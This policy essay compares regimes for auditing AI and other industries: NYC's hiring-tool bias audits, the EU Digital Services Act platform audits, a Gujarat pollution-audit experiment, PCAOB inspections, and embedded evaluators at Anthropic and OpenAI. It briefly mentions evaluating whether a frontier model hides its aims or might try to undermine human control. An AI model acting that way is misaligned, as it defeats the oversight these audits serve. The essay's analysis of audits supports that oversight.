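In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that Congress make outside checks compulsory for frontier developers. His proposed legislation covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

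Under this plan, the company would still write the first risk assessment, but outsiders, some working inside the company, would test it. Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps" to embedding evaluators. This is a generous reading, because the accord asks for an external auditor or evaluator but, as Mascellino describes it, does not promise employee-level access.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks had made a similar case in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported his suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*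 (2026) also raises the possibility that the big companies want rules that protect their market position and keep out competitors.

This objection has some merit. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, even a limited audit would be a trivial cost for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. Large companies could also press for criteria that they already meet. However, a revenue threshold like California's would spare small developers most of the cost, and the accord leaves even more of the standard-setting to large companies. The objection is a good reason to keep auditees from writing the audit criteria, but a much weaker reason to let them go unaudited.

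The proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But any bill could still face resistance from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

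### The regimes compared

| Regime | First assessor | Outside check | What the regulator receives | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control (from December 2027) | Provider | None required | Documents on request | Database entry and declaration, with some exceptions | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, notified body (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider, before the notified body decides | Notified body, or a public authority for some biometric systems | Notice of certificates; the full file on request | CE mark; a database entry for most Annex III systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
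| EU Code of Practice | Model provider | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Framework and Model Reports | Summaries, where needed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the Act |
| US bank guidance | Bank's developers and validators | Government examiners | Validation records, when examiners ask | Normally nothing | None for ignoring the guidance; action against unsafe practices |
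| California SB 53 | Developer | None required; the developer discloses any it used | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework and release reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | None required | Incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework and release reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Company's internal team | External auditor, with no date to finish | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | None |

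## What happened when public bodies rechecked AI audits?

Most laws requiring AI audits are too new to have produced results. New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms, are older and have produced some. Both require a yearly audit by an independent outsider, and researchers and public officials have since rechecked the auditors' work.

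### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. According to the law firm summary *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

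*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor works out the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. For example, if a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

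If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one ninth of a man's.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although it could still face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

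Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but another employer using the same software does not if it gives the score 30% and an interview 40%. Applicants cannot see these weights.

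The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, sometimes pooled from several employers, but may use test data if there are too few. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the law allows auditors to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the report discloses the choice.

### What researchers found

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

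The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination case could cost. In the audits they found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may not have published their audits.

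Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who said vendors were reluctant to release data for fear of exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information. The law puts duties only on employers, so employers and auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One client without gender data assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. One auditor said that someone auditing in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

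The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the calculations, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that other people's audits had been done properly. A few employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor, which made those audits first-party audits.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The two studies counted different things, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier finding, though it looks much worse. An audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

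They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the results considerably. For example, if a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.90. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 180 / 600, or 30%, and their ratio to 0.60. If half of them were, the ratio would be 0.72.

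Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing this information. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, or 28% if the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. These figures are limits on what could be true. The real ratios may be close to the published ones, but a reader can't check.

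A few audits had no connection to any real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. When scores are random, about half of any large group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits, describes how the state did the review. State auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, studied the department's procedures, tested its complaint system, and re-examined 32 companies whose published bias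 audits the department had already reviewed.

The department had found one problem at those 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Some of these may not be actual violations, and one company may have several, so 17 is not the number of companies that broke the law. Both teams reviewed the same companies, so the difference must come from how they reviewed them. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

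The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. Neither review can show how many other employers needed an audit and never got one.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since few applicants would know that an employer had used an unaudited tool.

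The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to repair the complaint system, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. It also declined to fully investigate the problems the state auditors had identified, so most of the 17 potential violations may remain unconfirmed.

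According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. This contradicts Wright and colleagues, who had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

There is little sign that enforcement has changed since then. In late August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described stricter enforcement as possible if the department carried out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

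Other states have chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they publish an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but drops the compulsory audit and relies on notices to applicants and employees. Courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

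The researchers in New York worked from published reports, and Timko and Schmidt's list of the state auditors' methods does not include recalculating any ratio from applicants' records. These checks could reveal a missing table or an auditor's conflict of interest, but not that an employer had given its auditor only the favourable records.

### The Digital Services Act's yearly audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an audit of every online platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company pays for the audit, which covers duties ranging from advertising to the protection of children. Many of these duties involve AI systems, such as recommender systems that choose what users see and software that removes illegal posts.

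The detailed rules are in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks it used.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for any of these conclusions, meaning high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who cannot reach it must explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the platform's legal duties, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails them all.

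Before hiring an auditor, the platform must check that the firm is independent and has no conflicts of interest. In particular, it should check whether the firm has sold it other services, such as designing its internal controls or testing its content moderation. A firm that audits the company's accounts may also do the DSA audit. The platform must not influence the choice of methods or the conclusions, but the auditor uses the benchmarks the platform monitors its own compliance with as the starting point for the audit criteria.

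The regulation's template for audit reports requires far more information than a New York employer has to publish. Auditors must name each member of the team, describe what that person did, and declare their interests. For each duty, they must give the criteria, the threshold at which an error would matter, the planned procedures, and any later changes to those procedures. They must justify their sample sizes and how they drew the samples. They must also attach the contract with the platform, the analysis of what could go wrong with the audit, and the results of any tests.

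The platform sends the report to the Commission and a national regulator. If the auditor has made recommendations, the platform responds in a separate audit implementation report, using another template from the regulation. The platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But the public may not see everything. Google (2025), for example, labelled its published implementation report a "Non-Confidential Version".

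### Results of the first two rounds

| Round | Services audited | Negative results | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Choice of auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 18 services received a negative report | Mostly positive, with or without comments; negative only for X; no opinion for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits |
| 2025 | 23 (21 platforms and 2 search engines) | Content moderation drew the most negative opinions | No conclusion for X where the Commission was investigating | Of the original 19, only X and AliExpress changed auditors |

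*From regulation to reality*, an article in the Dutch professional magazine Compact, gives the count of negative reports. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, reports the number of services in the second round and the result on content moderation in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The information on systemic risks and auditors comes from *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), an analysis for a research group at the University of Amsterdam.

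Auditors assessed the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. One failure was enough to make the overall opinion negative, so 18 negative reports out of 19 don't necessarily show that the auditors were very strict. They were evidently willing to fail their clients on some duties, but almost never on the broadest ones. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce their risks, such as those to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate. Only X's auditor reached a negative conclusion on either article.

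### Vague criteria and withheld opinions

Auditors had no settled standard for deciding whether a platform had assessed a risk to "civic discourse" well enough. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure: whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that matched the law.

A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. In those recommendations, no auditor said that the company should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required the auditor to decide what counts as critical.

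The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms, also advised its members that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. Its stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suggests the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. The four withheld opinions in the table follow this advice.

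The Commission had partly anticipated the complaint about criteria. Under its regulation, auditors are to start from the platform's benchmarks, but can criticise them by drawing on official guidelines, enforcement decisions and court rulings. Few of these existed in the first round. The regulation also describes audits as only one of several sources that regulators can use, so the Commission does not need auditors to settle what the law means. But as of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation. Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that they have a legal basis for doing so.

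Disclosing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders see what standard a platform set itself, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts them among the reports' few useful disclosures. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms' standardised methods might stifle more ambitious ways of examining algorithms.

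### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. Unlike the firms that withheld opinions, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, still reached conclusions. It found that X had failed to comply with parts of Articles 34 and 35.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately but did not produce that assessment. X also treated its policy of leaving up more borderline posts but showing them to fewer people only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

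X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the investigation was still open, the meaning of the law was uncertain, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating, although FTI had given a negative one the year before. The law allows a platform to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it, so the change alone does not prove that X was looking for a milder auditor.

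On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. The fine did not settle whether FTI had been right, because it did not cover X's handling of systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating. The transparency duties had also been under investigation since 2023. If BDO applied its policy to all of them, its late-November report gave no verdict on the duties for which X was fined a week or two later.

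The main weakness of withholding opinions during an investigation is that readers learn least about the duties most in doubt, because the Commission is most likely to investigate where it suspects a breach. An investigation and the appeals that follow can last for years. FTI's report shows that an auditor can reach a conclusion from the available evidence and let the Commission reach its own.

### When the auditor has to run a test

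Under the Commission's regulation, the auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must also analyse evidence about whether the platform fulfilled each duty, but has to test this directly only if there is reasonable doubt or the auditor considers a test necessary. According to the regulation's preamble, which explains the rules but is not binding, audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, such as independently reproducing accuracy figures.

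A video platform might say that its filter keeps self-harm videos away from children, and use a review of the filter every three months as its benchmark. The auditor could confirm that all four reviews took place, check that the review procedure works as described, and find nothing suspicious in the platform's figures. The audit could then reach a positive conclusion even though nobody has opened a test account as a 14-year-old and counted the videos that got through. An auditor who mainly reads the platform's documents is also less likely to find the reasonable doubt that would make a test compulsory.

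A regulator could address gaps in both New York and EU audits by checking a few claims itself. In New York, the auditor has to calculate an outcome but may never see records the employer left out, so the regulator could ask an employer for the complete applicant log behind one impact ratio and recalculate it. An EU auditor can examine the company's systems and staff but might not measure the outcome, so the regulator could run its own test sessions. If the company's filter let through a self-harm video in one of every ten sessions, 29 randomly chosen sessions would have a 95% chance of catching at least one such video.

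## Who pays the auditors, and who inspects them?

Employers in New York and online platforms in the EU choose and pay the firms that audit them. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Ordinary audits don't show how often auditors are lenient for that reason, because nobody knows what a disinterested auditor would have reported. A group of economists measured this by changing the audit rules for some factories in India but not others.

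### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited each plant three times, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

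The plants chose and paid their auditors, under rules that were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, before the study began, the regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

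The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

- **Choice of auditor.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
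- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. At those plants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. This share was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower at the plants under the new rules.

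Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's audits under each. The improvement remained, which suggests that it came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

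The experiment cannot show how much of this came from changing who pays, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, apart from the accuracy pay that started a year later. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a generous fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings. Rechecks alone do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. An auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. The researchers have some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate benefit, but it does not come from random assignment.

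### What carries over to AI

New York's audits of hiring tools closely resemble Gujarat's. Many employers need the same calculation, several firms can do it, and a second auditor with the applicant records should get the same impact ratio. The city could charge each employer a flat fee, assign the auditor, and use employers' full logs to recalculate a random fifth of the ratios. This would require more money and a change in the law, but no new research.

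Audits of the most capable models differ from pollution audits in ways that matter for each part of the package. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one was careless or lying, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model hides its aims. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a second team's verdict, they would learn to predict that team's opinion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

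Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work with several developers, so a random draw would often pick the same one.

Rechecks depend on volume. If an auditor files k false readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that none of them is rechecked is

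0.8^k

If one reading in five is rechecked, the chance that no false reading is rechecked is 80% for a team with one false reading but only 11% for a team with ten. A Gujarat audit team could visit 15 plants a year, three times each, so a team that habitually invented readings would soon be rechecked. A frontier evaluator might publish only three reviews of a company in a year, so if one review in five were rechecked, a bad one would probably be missed. Rechecking a fifth of the test results and factual claims in every review would be a stronger deterrent, and the second team would not have to settle the hardest judgments.

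Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on an honest report by ordering a plant closed or having its electricity cut off. No American regulator has a comparable duty to act when an evaluator says that a model is dangerous, so Gujarat's drop in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI than its more honest reporting. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Ways of paying

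Credit ratings offer weaker evidence on the same question. Companies that borrow money usually pay the agency that rates their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Nobody assigned the agencies at random, so something else about those borrowers could explain part of the difference.

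In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and that no standard exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

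*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An audit by a customer is normally a second-party audit, and in this case the auditee is also paying the customer.

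The main ways of paying leave different pressures on the auditor:

| Who pays | Example | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee, which also chooses the auditor | EU platform audits; Accenture at Anthropic | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| The auditee, but before the result is known | A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies | The auditee can go elsewhere next time |
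| A pool, with someone else assigning the auditor | The Gujarat experiment | Large contributors may want a say in how the pool works |
| Donors | METR | Donors have interests of their own and can stop giving |
| Taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute | Ministers can cut the budget or change the priorities |
| Investors or buyers | Investor-paid credit ratings | Payers want to keep the results to themselves |

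Cost is not the main obstacle to a pool. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit costs $1 million or more. Annual audits of a dozen developers might therefore start at about $12 million, while Anthropic's planned investment alone averages at least $200 million a year. A pool would need somebody to collect the money, set the fees and assign the auditors. If the companies ran the pool together, they would choose their auditors as a group, which is only a modest improvement on each company choosing its own.

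### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

American companies still choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress considered making companies change auditors regularly, and three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour. Congress did not adopt the proposal, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects them and can fine them. A compulsory fee on public companies provides most of the PCAOB's money, so an audit firm cannot choose its inspector or withhold payment.

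Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of each firm's audits, mostly those they consider risky and a few at random. In each, they concentrate on difficult areas, such as how a bank estimated its loan losses. They don't redo the audit, but read the working papers and question the audit team to judge whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

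PCAOB staff reported that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had issued an opinion without enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These figures don't measure how often companies' accounts are wrong, because accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little work. They also don't estimate the rate for all audits, because the inspectors choose audits where they expect to find problems. Targeting inspections this way is better for finding the worst cases, but random rechecks like Gujarat's are better for learning how common a problem is.

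The law keeps inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control system out of the public report unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but their clients' investors do not learn about the weaknesses in the meantime.

The inspector also needs political support to keep operating. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision did not pass the Senate.

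Security auditing relies on peer review, a gentler check. Many software companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Under a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, another accounting firm examines a sample of that firm's work every three years. The reviewed firm normally selects and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. But reviewers know the work well, and a new profession with few experts could set up peer review sooner than a government inspectorate.

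### Proposals for AI auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues proposed that the law require companies to disclose the key findings of their AI audits, and that the field formally evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them. Disclosure lets any competent reader check an audit. Without the summaries that employers in New York had to publish, Gerchick and colleagues could not have discovered that some auditors had tested hiring tools on randomly generated scores. The main drawback, which New York also shows, is that an employer that expects an embarrassing result can decide that its tool is exempt and publish nothing. Disclosure therefore works best when someone other than the company decides whether it needs an audit.

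Accreditation bodies already assess the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Extending this to everyone who audits AI would let buyers exclude obvious amateurs. But accreditation requires criteria, and evaluators do not yet agree on methods. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Strict early criteria could also shut out useful outsiders. ProPublica's reporters might not have qualified to audit the reoffending score, and the company that sold it could easily have dismissed their findings for that reason. A sensible compromise would be to require accreditation for audits required by law and leave everyone else free to investigate.

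Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a body that would do for frontier AI roughly what the PCAOB does for company accounts. If an evaluator reported that a developer's staff consider a safeguard reliable, this body could read the interview notes, find out how many people the evaluator asked, and see whether anyone disagreed. It could later compare the evaluator's verdicts with the incidents that followed.

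The new body would need capable inspectors, but most people who can do this work are employed by AI developers or evaluators, so it would have to hire them away or do without them. Inspectors might also go easy on a firm they hoped to join. Checking paperwork takes less expertise than checking technical judgments, so the body would be tempted to concentrate on paperwork, as the first EU platform audits did. Access would also be difficult. Solaiman noted that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, and the developer would have to release these to yet another organisation.

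Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods, during which a person who leaves a developer may not audit it, or a person who leaves an auditor may not join a company it audited. The main objection is again the shortage of people. Someone who has just left a developer's safety team may be the best person to find what that team missed, and their knowledge may be obsolete after two years. The rule is more valuable for people moving from auditors to developers. An evaluator who hopes for a much better paid job at the company being audited has a reason to be agreeable, and banning that move does not weaken the evaluation.

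An offer to buy an auditing firm raises the same problem as job offers to its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company and one of OpenAI's four new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. A cooling-off rule written for employees would not have covered the purchase.

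The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in three areas: independence from the developer, access to what the evaluation requires, and transparency about how it was done. An evaluator can cite the standard in negotiations and tell a developer that it does not work on worse terms. But no law requires anyone to follow AEF-1, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator willing to accept less. The standard therefore works only if few evaluators are willing to do so or customers refuse to trust those that are.

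### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them.

Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in them. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture as examples. Its report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified,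 without revealing what they cover. Anthropic had broader power over the review METR published on 5 November. METR discloses that the company could redact any non-public information from that review.

Anthropic also thinks evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard, but Accenture does not if it takes Anthropic's fees and relies heavily on Anthropic's software. A developer can use both, but a clean verdict from Accenture deserves less weight than the same verdict from an evaluator that Anthropic does not pay.

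OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, are tighter. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

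That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a training run. If there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was.

The three conditions that changed together in Gujarat give a rough test for these arrangements:

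| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic |
| Who rechecks the work? | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Independent engineers | No public body | No public body |

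METR's arrangement improves on the old Gujarat rules only in how the auditor is paid, and Accenture's doesn't improve on them at all. Both have far deeper access than a pollution auditor who visits three times a year, but access only improves what an auditor can find out, and the Gujarat auditors were already able to measure the pollution correctly.

### Is METR independent enough?

In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said that nobody should consider those models audited. Its priority was to develop evaluation methods that governments, companies or other auditors could use.

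METR's work has since grown, and others now describe it in bolder terms. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could verify a company's safety commitments, and compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A few days later, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, for four main reasons.

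METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges does not identify a review that these ties distorted, but the rules for accountants do not require such evidence, because outsiders can rarely get it.

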